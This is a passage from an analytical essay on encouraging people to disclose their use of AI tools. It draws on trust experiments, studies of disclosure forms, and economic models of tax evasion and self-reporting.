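Other evidence does support the general finding. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (Du and He, 2026) surveyed 1,346 Chinese university students and found that those with a greater fear of negative evaluation were more inclined to conceal their AI use (a standardised coefficient of 0.38, where 0 means no association). That fear was associated with the perceived risk of using AI (0.34), with stigma (0.29) and, more weakly, with uncertainty about the rules (0.18). Clearer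 rules would probably help, but students who know the rules may still fear how the reader will judge them. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (Du and He, 2026), a separate survey of 546 students, found that those who saw their university as fair and supportive felt safer, and that those who felt safer were more willing to disclose. Both surveys collected all their data at one point in time, so concealment may also cause some of the fear.

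### What honesty costs

Much of people's fear of being judged for using AI seems justified, which limits how far an overseer can encourage disclosure by reassuring them. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people trust someone less after that person discloses AI use. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The tasks ranged from communication and analytics to art, and the people who disclosed included supervisors, subordinates and professors.

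Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to legitimacy, because others saw work done with AI as less proper. The loss occurred however the disclosure was framed, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Evaluators who liked technology and thought AI was accurate penalised disclosure less, but still penalised it. An overseer therefore cannot prevent the loss just by making everyone disclose their AI use.

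Exposure by a third party damaged trust even more than disclosure did. For trust, then, people are better off declaring their AI use only if they expect to be found out. In an article on a University of Arizona site, the two researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether the trust penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

Backers on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter risk their own money, whereas participants in an experiment lose nothing by distrusting someone. From 29 August 2023, Kickstarter required creators to state whether and how they had used AI in a project. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, studied 35,832 projects from the year before and the year after. They identified AI-related projects by keyword and used a method called difference-in-differences to compare how funding changed for these and other projects. Relative to other projects, funds raised by AI-related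 projects fell by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the policy, which makes the comparison more credible.

However, the figures don't isolate the effect of disclosure. The keywords matched about 15% of all projects, but only about 6% of projects after the policy carried a disclosure, so many projects in the AI-related group apparently disclosed nothing. Anything else that put backers off AI projects after August 2023, such as a glut of them, would also have contributed to the fall.

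Wang and Liang's results on wording are more useful to someone drafting a form. Projects lost more when AI had done most of the work. Statements that were specific, or that sounded personal and candid, reduced the loss, while very enthusiastic ones increased it. In follow-up experiments, people who read a specific statement thought the creator more competent and worried less about "AI washing", or misleading claims about AI. Schilke and Reimann found that framing does not prevent the loss of trust, but the size of the loss can still vary. A form that asks for specifics may therefore somewhat reduce the penalty for honesty.

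Disclosure can also raise trust. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with a background in machine learning to rate abstracts of research papers. A person had written some abstracts, an LLM had written others, and an LLM had edited the rest. About half the readers knew which was which. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust was as follows.

| Abstract | Readers not told | Readers told |
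|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by a person, edited by an LLM | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by an LLM | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Readers who knew the origin of the abstracts had more trust in the human and edited ones. Akpinar and colleagues report that these readers also had positive trust in the fully AI-written ones, but the average hardly changed. Readers who had to guess the origin were right in 35 of 98 cases, about the rate expected by chance, and they suspected some AI involvement in all three kinds of abstract.

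This may explain part of the conflict with Schilke and Reimann. When readers already suspect everyone of using AI, an author who keeps quiet doesn't get full credit for human work, and a statement that AI only edited the text can reassure them. But in the experiment, the researchers told the readers about the AI use, and the readers were judging a text. An author who admits AI use to a colleague is in a weaker position. The experiment is therefore better evidence for labels that readers believe than for self-reports in general.

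### Users who see nothing to declare

Fear seems to matter less among freelancers. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 of them. Sixteen said they disclosed AI use only if a client asked, and five volunteered it. Most of those who kept quiet did so because they found disclosure unnecessary or awkward, like telling a boss which email program they use, not because they feared the client's reaction.

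The researchers then surveyed 100 freelancers and 145 clients. Only a minority of clients (25.9%) expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, and even fewer freelancers (8.6%) said they would. About 54% of freelancers and 41% of clients thought disclosure was unnecessary.

Part of the gap exists because almost two thirds of workers wrongly thought that clients could usually recognise AI use from the finished work, and so took a client's silence as consent. Clients rated their own ability to recognise it at 3.1 out of 5, barely above the midpoint. A client could correct this with one sentence in the job description saying that they can't tell and would like to know.

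Written policies were of limited help because workers often read them differently from the clients who wrote them. Hwang and colleagues showed clients' AI policies to another 100 workers and asked what each policy allowed. The workers' and clients' readings differed especially for policies that allowed AI for "minor" or "major" tasks. For example, workers considered drafting an email minor, while clients considered it major if the email went to a customer. Some policies that banned AI still allowed it for drafting or administrative work, and others told workers to use "common sense".

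The duty to disclose caused similar confusion. Under permissive policies, most clients considered disclosure unnecessary, but about half of workers thought they had to disclose AI use without being asked. Under a ban, clients expected workers who used AI anyway to say so, but workers often reasoned that disclosure would only confirm their misconduct. A policy therefore has to state separately what users may do and what they must report. Workers who had dealt with explicit AI policies before understood new ones better, so some of the confusion may pass with experience.

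### Which uses to declare

Many existing rules leave it unclear what people must disclose. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined 65 leading computer science conferences and found disclosure policies at 35. Of these, 21 rely on the policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which tells authors to disclose when in doubt. Two other large societies, AAAI and IEEE, ask authors to disclose any use of generative AI. None of the three societies specifies what details a disclosure must contain.

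Under a duty to declare any AI use, nobody has to judge whether their own use was important. But the duty also covers grammar checkers, and once nearly everyone has something to declare, the important cases are hard to find.

Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest setting the duty to disclose AI use separately for each task. They asked 109 computer science researchers how necessary disclosure is for each of 21 tasks, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, proposing hypotheses 3.54, writing or editing code 2.96 and finding relevant literature 2.46. Scores rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work with little checking, and fell by almost as much when the author did most of the work and checked the output closely. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose making disclosure mandatory for tasks that score at least 3.5, recommended from 2.5 to 3.5 and optional below that.

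In the middle category, disclosure is only recommended, so when an author doesn't mention using AI for code, the editor can't tell whether they used none or ignored the recommendation. The average score is also a poor guide to harm, because it puts code in this category even though a mistake in AI-written code can invalidate a paper's main result. It would be better to have just two categories, uses that people must declare and uses they need not mention.

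To decide which uses of AI people should have to disclose, overseers can ask themselves what they would do differently after learning of each one. An editor who learns that AI wrote the analysis code can ask for the code and have someone run it. An employer who learns that customer records went into a public chatbot can contact the provider and warn the customers. If overseers would do nothing differently, the use can stay off the disclosure form.

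Hwang and colleagues propose a "disclosure ladder", in which the duty to disclose grows with the AI's contribution. Minor uses need no disclosure, supportive uses need a brief note, and substantive uses need a summary of the process, while full automation may need approval beforehand. This saves effort, but it works only if people agree on which level a use belongs to, and the same study shows that workers and clients disagree about what is minor. Each level therefore needs examples. A threshold such as "more than 20% of the text" is harder to apply, because after several rounds of editing nobody can tell how much of the text came from a chatbot.

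### Why a high declaration rate may carry little information

Mohapatra and Pruthi also collected 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences. Of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 64% included one, as did 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. These rates are far higher than in most journals, but the content of the statements is less encouraging.

| Task | Need to disclose, according to researchers (1–5) | Share of ICLR statements | Share of EMNLP statements |
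|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the paper for readability | below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Translating the paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |

Authors most often declared using AI for editing, which researchers thought rarely needed disclosing. Editing may be the most common use, or authors may be declaring harmless uses and leaving out the rest. But in the economics papers Fourie studied, most of the disclosures he could assess were about other uses.

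Ninety-five ICLR submissions with no authors in common included the same statement, word for word, that an LLM had only polished the language and had played no part in the ideas, methods or analysis. A detector flagged the statement as AI-written. The statement may be true of all 95 papers, but authors can paste in ready-made text without thinking about how they used the LLM, so it mainly shows that they knew they had to include a statement.

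An editor can get a high rate of declarations and still learn nothing about which papers contain AI-generated data. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 papers contain such data, and that 64% of authors declare that AI polished their text, with the same rate among those who generated data and those who didn't. Then 640 papers carry a declaration, and 128 of those contain generated data. That is 20%, the same share as among all papers.

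Now suppose the form asks specifically about generated data. Of the 200 authors who used it, 120 admit it, and 8 of the other 800 tick "yes" by mistake. Generated data is then present in 120 of the 128 papers that declare it (94%) and in 80 of the 872 that don't (about 9%). The declaration rate has dropped from 64% to 13%, but the declarations are far more useful. An overseer who sets staff a target for the number of declarations is likely to get more of the less useful kind.

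### What the form looks like and who reads it

An instruction in prose is easy to overlook, even for people who have just read it. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) asked 31 academics to write an AI disclosure for one of their own papers. The researchers first told them to name the tool and its version, explain what they had used it for and where in the paper, and accept responsibility for the content. Only 16% mentioned where in the paper they had used AI.

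The academics then filled in DAISY, an online form that asks about six activities, such as coding, drafting and language editing, and turns the answers into a statement. The share that gave the location rose to 81%, and the share that described the extent of AI use rose from 13% to 74%. On average, the statements met 4.4 of six criteria for completeness, up from 1.9. Everyone wrote their own version first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. A complete statement can also be false. But replacing a blank box with separate fields takes very little effort, and the academics felt no less comfortable with the result.

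The form also reminded people of tools they had forgotten using or had not thought of as AI. One participant thought they had nothing to disclose until they filled it in and realised that translation software and an advanced grammar checker counted. Another first wrote that they had used GPT-4o, then changed this to ChatGPT 5.2. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people worked on writing tasks with and without AI and, a week later, often misremembered which ideas had been their own. A paper can take a year to write, so authors should keep notes on their AI use as they write. An employer can ask about AI use at the end of each project instead of once a year.

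Authors should have to state on the form which tasks they did not use AI for, as well as which they did. About half of the ICLR statements included this, although the researchers in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey considered it the least necessary detail. Readers may have little use for it, but it helps an overseer because many people who would leave out their use of AI on data will hesitate to tick "no" and make a false statement. By contrast, 71% of the surveyed researchers wanted authors to accept responsibility for the content. Accepting responsibility reveals nothing about how they used AI, so a journal can make it a standard condition of submission.

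The studies of lost trust suggest that people will be less candid if the person who reads their answers also judges their work. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that authors who disclose AI translation may reveal that they are not native English speakers, which could bias reviewers against them. They suggest hiding such disclosures during review, but putting the mandatory items in a separate field on the submission form that reviewers and the area chairs who oversee them can see. A journal that worries about bias could instead show the answers only to the editor, who would check the important uses. In a company, the answers could go to a small data-protection team that has no say in pay or promotion.

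### Permission for otherwise forbidden uses

Some people have a good reason to do what a rule forbids. For such cases, anti-doping organisations grant therapeutic use exemptions, which allow athletes to take a banned substance as medical treatment. SEARADO's *Criteria for Granting TUE* lists four criteria, all of which must be met. The athlete must need the substance for a diagnosed condition, and it must not significantly enhance performance beyond a return to normal health. There must be no reasonable permitted alternative, and the need must not result from earlier unauthorised use of a banned substance.

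In New Zealand, a medical professional fills in the application for a therapeutic use exemption and attaches detailed evidence, and a committee reviews it. The athlete learns the outcome, any conditions and an expiry date within 21 days, according to the Sport Integrity Commission. An athlete with an exemption who then tests positive for the substance avoids a sanction. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *International Standard for Therapeutic Use Exemptions* also requires strict confidentiality and sets out how one organisation can recognise another's exemption.

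A conference that bans LLMs in reviewing could use the same approach for a reviewer with severe dyslexia. Someone who has no part in judging the papers would give the reviewer permission, on application, to use a named tool for a stated purpose until a stated date. The authors and other reviewers would not need to know. If someone later accused the reviewer of using an LLM, the permission would be a defence. Unlike a plain ban, this gives people with a legitimate need a reason to come forward.

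The model has limits. Doctors can document an illness, but employees have no comparable evidence that they need a chatbot to meet a deadline. Athletes also have a strong reason to apply because a test may catch them, while AI users are less likely to be caught. Someone with a report due on Friday can't wait 21 days and may well go ahead without permission, as people do when software approval is slow.

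Anti-doping rules have had to allow for urgency and differing stakes. WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process* summarises changes proposed for 2027, including a comment recognising that athletes may start treatment before they have an exemption. According to WADA, a later draft still requires prior approval for international- and national-level athletes but allows flexibility for others. An overseer of AI could likewise require individual approval only for high-stakes exceptions to a ban, such as putting patient data into an outside service. For anything less serious, a general permission with a duty to declare is probably enough.

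### A poor question and a better one

A journal might ask its authors:

> Did you use AI in preparing this paper? If so, please give details.

Authors have to guess whether a grammar checker counts as AI use and how much detail to give. They don't know who will read the answer or whether it could hurt their chances. "Yes, to improve readability" would be a complete answer, even from an author who also had a chatbot generate the data.

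The version below names specific acts and requires an answer about each. It leaves out uses the editor would not act on, and it explains who reads the answers. If the journal breaks the promise in the last paragraph, authors will soon learn to answer "no" even when they have used AI.

> Did you or a co-author use a chatbot, coding assistant or other AI tool for any of the following in this paper? Please answer yes or no to each.
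>
> 1. Proposing a hypothesis or designing the study
> 2. Generating, cleaning or labelling data
> 3. Writing or changing code that produced a reported result
> 4. Analysing data or interpreting results
> 5. Drafting or translating a paragraph or more of the text
>
> For each yes, name the tool, say where in the paper you used its output, and describe how you checked it. You don't need to report help with spelling, grammar, formatting or finding literature.
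>
> Only the handling editor will see your answers before the decision. The editor may ask for your data or code, but will not count a yes against the paper. Knowingly giving a false no breaches the journal's policy.

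## Making honest reporting the better choice

A clear form makes it easier to be honest, but people who lose more by declaring their AI use than by hiding it still have a reason to give a false answer. A short calculation compares the two losses. Let q be the detection probability, F the penalty for hidden use that the overseer finds, s the penalty for use that the user declares, and c everything else that declaring costs the user, such as time, reputation and new restrictions. A risk-neutral user, who cares only about the average outcome, declares when

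c + s < qF.

Suppose an analyst has used a chatbot to draft a report and should declare it. The paperwork and the damage to her standing would be as bad for her as losing 200 dollars. Her employer doesn't penalise declared use, but it finds 2% of hidden use and fines people 5,000 dollars when it does. If she hides her use, she loses 2% × 5,000 dollars, or 100 dollars, on average. That is half of what she would lose by declaring it, so she hides it.

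The employer can change her mind by finding more than 4% of hidden use, because 4% × 5,000 is 200. If a check catches hidden use half the time, the employer would have to check more than 8% of reports, up from 4% now. At 300 dollars a check, the cost for 1,000 reports would rise from 12,000 dollars to over 24,000.

Raising the fine above 10,000 dollars would have the same effect, but anyone the employer wrongly accused would also have to pay more, and managers might refuse to impose the higher fine.

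The employer could instead bring c below 100 dollars. If 140 of the 200 dollars comes from fear of what her manager will think, sending declarations to a separate data-protection team might remove most of that. But the manager could then no longer consider the declarations when judging her work.

Several small changes combined can also make declaring the better choice. If the employer finds 3% of hidden use and c falls to 140 dollars, hiding costs 150 dollars on average, which is more than c, so the analyst declares.

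People differ in what they have to lose by declaring their use of AI, so a policy will persuade some and not others. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, a 2026 paper, warns that hiring committees and grant panels may favour skilled users of generative AI over skilled researchers if they can't tell the two apart. A job candidate who stays silent can get credit for work that a chatbot did, and loses that credit by declaring it. People are therefore likely to have the most to lose when the decision matters most, and an overseer will hear mainly from those with little at stake.

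### Tax evasion as a gamble

The economists Allingham and Sandmo published the standard model of tax evasion in 1972. Sandmo's *An Evasive Topic* compares the taxpayer's decision to choosing between a safe investment and a risky one. Reported income is safe because the tax on it is certain. Hidden income is risky because the taxpayer pays nothing on it if the evasion succeeds and a penalty rate if it fails.

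Let t be the tax rate and θ the higher rate that people pay on hidden income when the authority finds it. A hidden dollar saves t if nobody finds it, and costs an extra θ − t if somebody does. The average gain is

(1 − q)t − q(θ − t) = t − qθ,

so it pays to hide some income whenever t is greater than qθ. With a tax rate of 30%, a penalty rate of 60% and a detection probability of 5%, hiding 1,000 dollars gains 300 − 30, or 270 dollars, on average.

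If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, as here, anyone with less than a 50% chance of detection should evade some tax. Sandmo puts realistic audit rates well below 10%, so the model seems to predict that nearly everyone evades. That doesn't happen, partly because employers' wage reports make detection almost certain for most workers. People may also overestimate the risk of an audit, fear disgrace or feel guilty about evading.

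In the model, risk aversion affects how much people hide but not whether they hide anything, because hiding a very small amount carries very little risk. The analyst, however, faces a fixed fine of $5,000, so if paying it would ruin her, she may declare even though hiding is cheaper on average. But a fixed fine gives someone who has already hidden one use of AI little reason to declare the next, if a single fine would cover both. Penalties should therefore rise with the amount or seriousness of what the user hid.

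### Charging less to people who report themselves

An overseer who wants to discourage an AI use, such as uploading customer data to a public chatbot, can let users report themselves without making that use more attractive. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how. People who report a harmful act always pay a charge s, while those who don't report it face a larger penalty F with probability q. If c is zero, people report whenever s is no more than qF.

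Suppose that the detection probability is 20% and the penalty 5,000 dollars, so breaking the rule costs 1,000 dollars on average. If the charge for those who report themselves is also 1,000 dollars, an employee who gains 1,200 dollars from an upload will go ahead with or without the reporting scheme, and one who gains 800 won't. The same people break the rule, but now they report it. (A charge slightly below 1,000 dollars gives them a positive reason to report and weakens deterrence only slightly.)

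The overseer saves effort by not investigating people who have confessed. If 300 of 1,000 employees broke the rule and all of them report it, a 20% check of the rest covers 140 people instead of 200. People who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a larger one.

The result holds even when checks make mistakes. But as Kaplow and Shavell point out, if all the guilty have reported themselves, everyone the overseer then punishes for a false report is innocent. Suppose that the employer checks one person in ten, and that a check catches half of rule-breakers and wrongly accuses 2% of everyone else. If none of the 300 rule-breakers report themselves, about 9% of accusations are false. If 280 of them report themselves, 58% are false. Because checks for AI use are often unreliable, an overseer needs a good appeal process, most of all when the reporting scheme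 is working well.

Handling reports and payments also costs money. Kaplow and Shavell find that for minor harms, it may not be worth having people report and pay. This is another reason to leave trivial uses of AI off the form.

### When declaring has a cost of its own

Kaplow and Shavell's basic model has no c, the cost of declaring, but for AI users c can be large. If declaring costs a person 200 dollars in reputation and time, the charge can be no higher than the expected penalty minus that cost, or qF − 200. With an expected penalty of 1,000 dollars, the overseer can charge up to 800. A user who is charged 800 dollars still loses 1,000 in total, so deterrence is unchanged, but 200 dollars of that loss brings the overseer no money. The analyst's expected penalty is 100 dollars, so her employer would have to pay her at least 100 dollars to declare.

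Deterrence weakens if users must first spend money to find out whether they have anything to report. A company may have to search its employees' accounts before it can declare how they use AI, and it pays for the search even if it finds nothing. To make the search worthwhile, the overseer has to set the charge for a reported breach further below the expected penalty for an unreported one. A breach then costs the company less, so it has less reason to prevent one.

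If the overseer accepts the use and only wants to know about it, the charge s should be zero, leaving only the penalty F for hidden use. The use doesn't need to be deterred, and any charge would discourage both declarations and useful work. In the simplest version of Kaplow and Shavell's model, the best charge is lower than the harm done by the act, so a harmless act should carry no charge.

A delay can discourage honest reporting, just as a fine can. If a journal automatically sends every paper that declares AI use to an extra reviewer, declaring it delays the paper by several weeks. An extra check may be justified when AI generated the data, but applying it to every declaration penalizes researchers for being honest.

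For forbidden use, setting s to zero would be a mistake if reporting had no other downside for employees. They could upload customer records, report it the same afternoon and face no consequences.

### A model of AI disclosure on content platforms

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) applies similar reasoning to platforms such as YouTube, which can require creators to label AI-generated content. Each creator makes one item, either by hand or more cheaply with AI. Viewers value the handmade item at 1 and the AI version at v, which may be higher or lower than 1. A label cuts the AI version's value to fv, where f varies from 0 to 1 between creators because some audiences mind AI more than others.

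Creators who use AI without saying so keep the full value v if the platform doesn't notice. If it does, the value drops to fkv, where k is a further loss of trust, and the platform imposes a penalty P. A creator who uses AI prefers to disclose it when

(1 − f)v < q(v − fkv + P).

This is the declaration inequality with s equal to zero. The left side is the creator's loss from labeling, and the right side is the detection probability times the creator's total loss if caught. Suppose v is 1, f is 0.7, k is 0.8 and the platform detects 60% of AI content. Without a formal penalty, the creator loses 0.3 by disclosing and an expected 0.6 × 0.44, or about 0.26, by hiding, so the creator hides. A penalty of 0.1 raises the expected loss from hiding to about 0.32, so the creator discloses.

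Wu and colleagues find that the platform earns more from mandatory disclosure only when AI content is of intermediate value and saves an intermediate share of production costs. Otherwise it earns more by relying on its own detection. For example, if AI content is 25% better than human content, then by their formulas mandatory disclosure earns the platform more when AI halves production costs, but not when it cuts them by 10% or 90%. This example uses the values from their charts (60% detection, k of 0.8, a 30% commission and a production cost of 0.5 for work made by hand).

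The platform earns a share of revenue but pays none of the production costs, so whether it gains from a duty to disclose AI use depends on how much money AI saves creators. When the savings are moderate, some creators use AI because it is cheap, even though their viewers dislike it, and the duty pushes them back to making their own work. When the savings are small, AI appeals mainly to creators whose viewers don't mind it much, so the duty drives away good content. When the savings are very large, nearly everyone uses AI, and labels reduce the value of most of what the platform offers.

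The best penalty also changes as AI improves. Under mandatory disclosure, the platform should at first set the penalty high enough to prevent all concealment, then lower it, and finally remove it. In the model, disclosure always makes AI use more visible, but it reduces creators' total profit. It also lowers the overall quality of content when AI work is better than human work, because some creators stop using AI.

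These results don't transfer easily to other overseers. "Optimal" here means most profitable for the platform, which loses money when a label puts viewers off. A hospital that wants to know whether patient records went into a chatbot has no such reason to stop asking when chatbots get better. In the model, the platform also benefits from knowing about AI use only through viewers' reactions.

Some of the model's assumptions are generous too. The platform classifies more than half of AI content correctly, far more than the detector in Fourie's study did, and creators who are wrongly flagged can clear themselves at no cost. Viewers in the model also assume that unlabelled content is human-made. If real viewers are as suspicious as the readers in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, creators gain less from hiding their AI use than they do in the model. The model is therefore most useful as a warning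 that an overseer who profits from AI use may prefer not to know about it.

### How people respond in experiments

Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, tested Kaplow and Shavell's result on 180 students. Each student chose how likely an "accident" would be, and safer choices earned less money. Students had a 60% chance of being audited, and an audit brought a $2.50 fine if there had been an accident, so the expected fine for an accident was $1.50. They could instead commit to disclosing any accident for a smaller but certain fine.

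| Fine for a disclosed accident | Students who chose to disclose | Expected accidents | Expected audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to disclose | – | 91.7 | 108 |
| $2.35 | 38 of 180 | 82.9 | 95.8 |
| $1.50 | 79 of 180 | 91.2 | 82.1 |
| $0.97 | 117 of 180 | 111.6 | 61.3 |

When the certain fine equalled the expected fine of 1.50 dollars, accidents hardly changed and the number of audits fell by about a quarter, as the theory predicts. A lower fine produced more disclosures but also more accidents, because the students took less care. Charging them 0.20 dollars to find out whether an accident had happened reduced the number who disclosed at the 0.97-dollar fine from 117 to 94, so even a small c can deter disclosure.

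The students did not all switch at the point where disclosure became cheaper. At 2.35 dollars, 38 disclosed although it cost them more on average, and at 0.97 dollars, 63 still did not disclose. Murphy and Stranlund think the students probably differed in their attitudes to risk. In a related experiment, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) also found that compliance responded less sharply to inspections and fines than their model predicted. An overseer who raises qF just above c should therefore expect more declarations, but far from full honesty.

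The wording of the question can matter even when the money doesn't change. *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling* (Friesen and Gangadharan, 2012) describes an experiment with 115 people in which hiding an accident cost less on average than reporting it. Reporting cost 12 dollars, while hiding carried a 50% chance of a 15-dollar fine. Participants reported only 15% of accidents, and 4% of participants reported every accident they had.

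Participants who could choose whether to report reported 10% of their accidents, while those who had to state whether or not they had had an accident reported 20%. The difference is uncertain (p = 0.09 in a simple test), although it was significant in an analysis that controlled for other factors. It was clearest among people who had taken more money than they had earned in an earlier task, who reported 18% of accidents when they had to make a statement and 5% when they didn't. This supports asking for an explicit yes or no about each use of AI, which takes almost no effort.

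### Beliefs, norms and penalties nobody applies

The analyst acts on her own estimate of the detection probability. If she thinks it is 5%, the expected penalty is 250 dollars and she declares, even though the real figure is 2%. If an overseer exaggerates the probability, people who hide their AI use for a year without trouble will probably lower their estimates. People's chances of being caught also differ. An employee might know that her risk is 8% on the office network but 0.5% on her own phone, where the expected penalty is only 25 dollars. Kaplow and Shavell give this kind of private knowledge as one reason why people don't report themselves.

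A severe penalty deters little if people doubt that it will be imposed. Employers cannot do much worse to most staff than dismiss them, and few would do so over an undeclared email draft. Sandmo also notes that discovering tax evasion does not guarantee a conviction, and evidence of AI use is often easier to dispute than an undeclared bank account. If an employer announces a $20,000 fine but imposes it in only one of every five proven cases, the average fine is $4,000. A $5,000 fine imposed in every proven case deters more and does less damage when it falls on an innocent person.

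Many people comply even when hiding carries no penalty. *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2016) studied a local Protestant church tax in Germany that the church had never enforced. About 21% of people still paid at least what they owed, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*. The researchers randomly assigned 35,603 people to different versions of the tax letter. Mentioning possible enforcement reduced evasion, and the researchers found no sign that it weakened people's sense of duty. A shorter, clearer letter raised previous evaders' payments by 43%, though from a very low base, since 92% of evaders had been paying nothing.

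A sense of duty makes hiding less attractive, so a user who feels it may declare even when qF is below c. But overseers can't necessarily rely on it, since about four in five of the church's taxpayers paid less than they owed. This evidence may also not apply to AI use, which many people don't think they need to report.

Norms can also change c. Suppose declaring AI use costs 200 dollars when few colleagues do it, because it attracts attention, but 80 dollars when most do. If the expected penalty for hiding it is 100 dollars, an office where everyone hides will stay that way, and so will one where everyone declares. A temporary effort, such as having all managers declare first, could then have a lasting effect. But this works only if declaring becomes less embarrassing as it spreads, and Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed AI use lost others' trust even when disclosure was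 mandatory.

When several people know about hidden use, each may worry that another will talk first. In the experiment *Ordered Leniency*, reducing penalties for early reporting led members of groups that had caused harm to report promptly. A similar rule could help when a team has used a forbidden tool. It seems excessive for ordinary use that only needs to be declared, because it would set co-authors against each other over a form they could fill in together.

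### Rewards for declaring

An overseer can also reward users for declaring. If the reward is worth g, the user declares when c + s − g is less than qF, so the analyst needs a reward of more than 100 dollars. *Rewarding Honest Taxpayers* (2022) describes the evidence on rewards for tax compliance as limited.

Rewards also go to people who would have declared their AI use anyway. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users already declare it, and a reward worth $150 persuades another 300. The employer pays 600 × $150, or $90,000, which is $300 for each extra declaration.

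In the German church study, some taxpayers could win money or recognition in a local newspaper if they paid. People who had paid more than they owed the year before gave more, but previous evaders became 1.3% more likely to evade and 16% less likely to increase their payment. J-PAL suggests that the rewards made a legal duty look voluntary. An employer who rewards declarations should therefore keep saying that declaring is compulsory.

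Rewards can also attract false declarations. In Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, innocent people have no reason to confess because confessing costs money, but a reward can give them one. Suppose someone who never used AI can fill in the form in 20 dollars' worth of time and receive a 150-dollar reward. If the employer checks 10% of declarations and takes back the rewards for false ones, lying still gains an average of 0.9 × 150 − 20, or 115 dollars. Deterring it would take a further penalty of more than 1,150 dollars, or more checks, which would use up some of the effort self-reporting was meant to save.

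Declarations that reveal little are probably a bigger problem than invented ones. If a journal offered faster review to papers that declared AI use, authors would have a reason to mention a grammar checker and leave out generated data. Rewarding everyone who completes the form, whatever they answer, avoids this but gives nobody a reason to declare AI use. If an employer paid a bonus for each declaration, staff would have a reason to split one project into five.

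Access to better tools is a more promising reward, because people who don't use AI have less reason to want it. An employee who declares that she has been using a personal chatbot could get an approved account with a stronger model within a few days, and help moving her work to it. The employer should offer the account for a specific task and ask what data the task involves, so that a vague declaration isn't enough to qualify. If the approved tool is good, she also has less reason to go back to the hidden one. Staff who have followed the rules should have another way to get a good tool, or they will have to break the rules to qualify.

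## Checking declarations against records and informants

An employer that finds only 2% of hidden AI use can find more by checking more reports, but comparing declarations with a record that someone else keeps is usually cheaper. Tax authorities have long done this, and some of the best evidence on how well it works comes from an experiment in Denmark.

### The Danish tax experiment

In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with the Danish tax agency to study about 42,800 taxpayers. According to their 2010 working paper, the agency picked half of the taxpayers at random in 2007 and audited every item on their returns. It gave these people no warning and did not tell them about the study. It did not audit the other half, even when a return would normally have triggered an audit.

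Danish employers, banks and pension funds report what they pay people directly to the tax agency. The agency enters these figures on a tax return and sends it to the taxpayer, who can correct it and add anything missing. About 95% of net income in the study came from such third-party reports, and the auditors found that people had evaded tax on only 0.3% of it. People reported the other 5% themselves. They had evaded tax on 37% of that income, which accounted for 87% of all the evasion the auditors found.

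The 37% may exaggerate the problem because it is a share of net income. People's self-reported gains and losses nearly cancel out, so the auditors' corrections look large beside the small amount left. Counting only positive income, the rates were 0.2% with third-party reports and 15.8% without. But the auditors could count only what they found, and self-reported income leaves few traces, so the true rates may be higher.

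Kleven and colleagues found that self-employed people evaded tax on 0.9% of the business income that a third party had reported, against 11.6% of the business income they were left to report themselves. The third-party record therefore seems to matter more than any difference in honesty between people who report their own income and others. But the study did not randomise which income third parties reported, and it warns against reading the whole difference as cause and effect.

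The result fits the standard model of tax evasion if the detection probability can differ between kinds of income. With a tax rate of 30% and a penalty rate of 60%, hiding 1,000 dollars gains 270 dollars on average when the detection probability is 5%. If an employer has already reported the income and the probability is 95%, hiding it loses 270 dollars on average, because the expected penalty of 570 dollars exceeds the 300 dollars of tax avoided. The same person could therefore sensibly declare a salary and hide income from a weekend job.

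The experiment also tested whether an audit changes what people report later. In the following year, the audited half raised their reported net income by 2,554 kroner (about 500 dollars) more than the other half did. That was 45% of the average amount the auditors had added to their returns. Almost all of the increase was in self-reported income. Third-party-reported income, where people had little left to hide, did not change significantly.

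Kleven and colleagues think the audits made people believe that evasion was more likely to be detected. Danish taxpayers usually learn of an audit only if the inspectors believe they have found something, so those who did had reason to think the agency was good at its job. An employee who watches an investigator search her laptop and miss her chatbot use may conclude that hidden use is less likely to be detected than she had thought.

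In 2008, a month before the filing deadline, the agency also sent letters to two thirds of the employees in the study, chosen at random. It told half of them that it would certainly examine their return, and the other half that there was a 50% chance. It reminded both groups that they could still change their returns. Among employees who got no letter, 13.4% adjusted the net income on the return the agency had filled in. Getting a letter raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, and nearly all the extra adjustments were upwards. Telling people that an audit was certain had about twice the effect of telling them the chance was 50%.

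The effect was small, probably in part because most employees' income was already on the form. The audit promised in a letter may also miss hidden income. An employer who announces checks on AI use can expect a similarly limited effect if staff doubt the checks will find anything.

### Why the American figures differ even more

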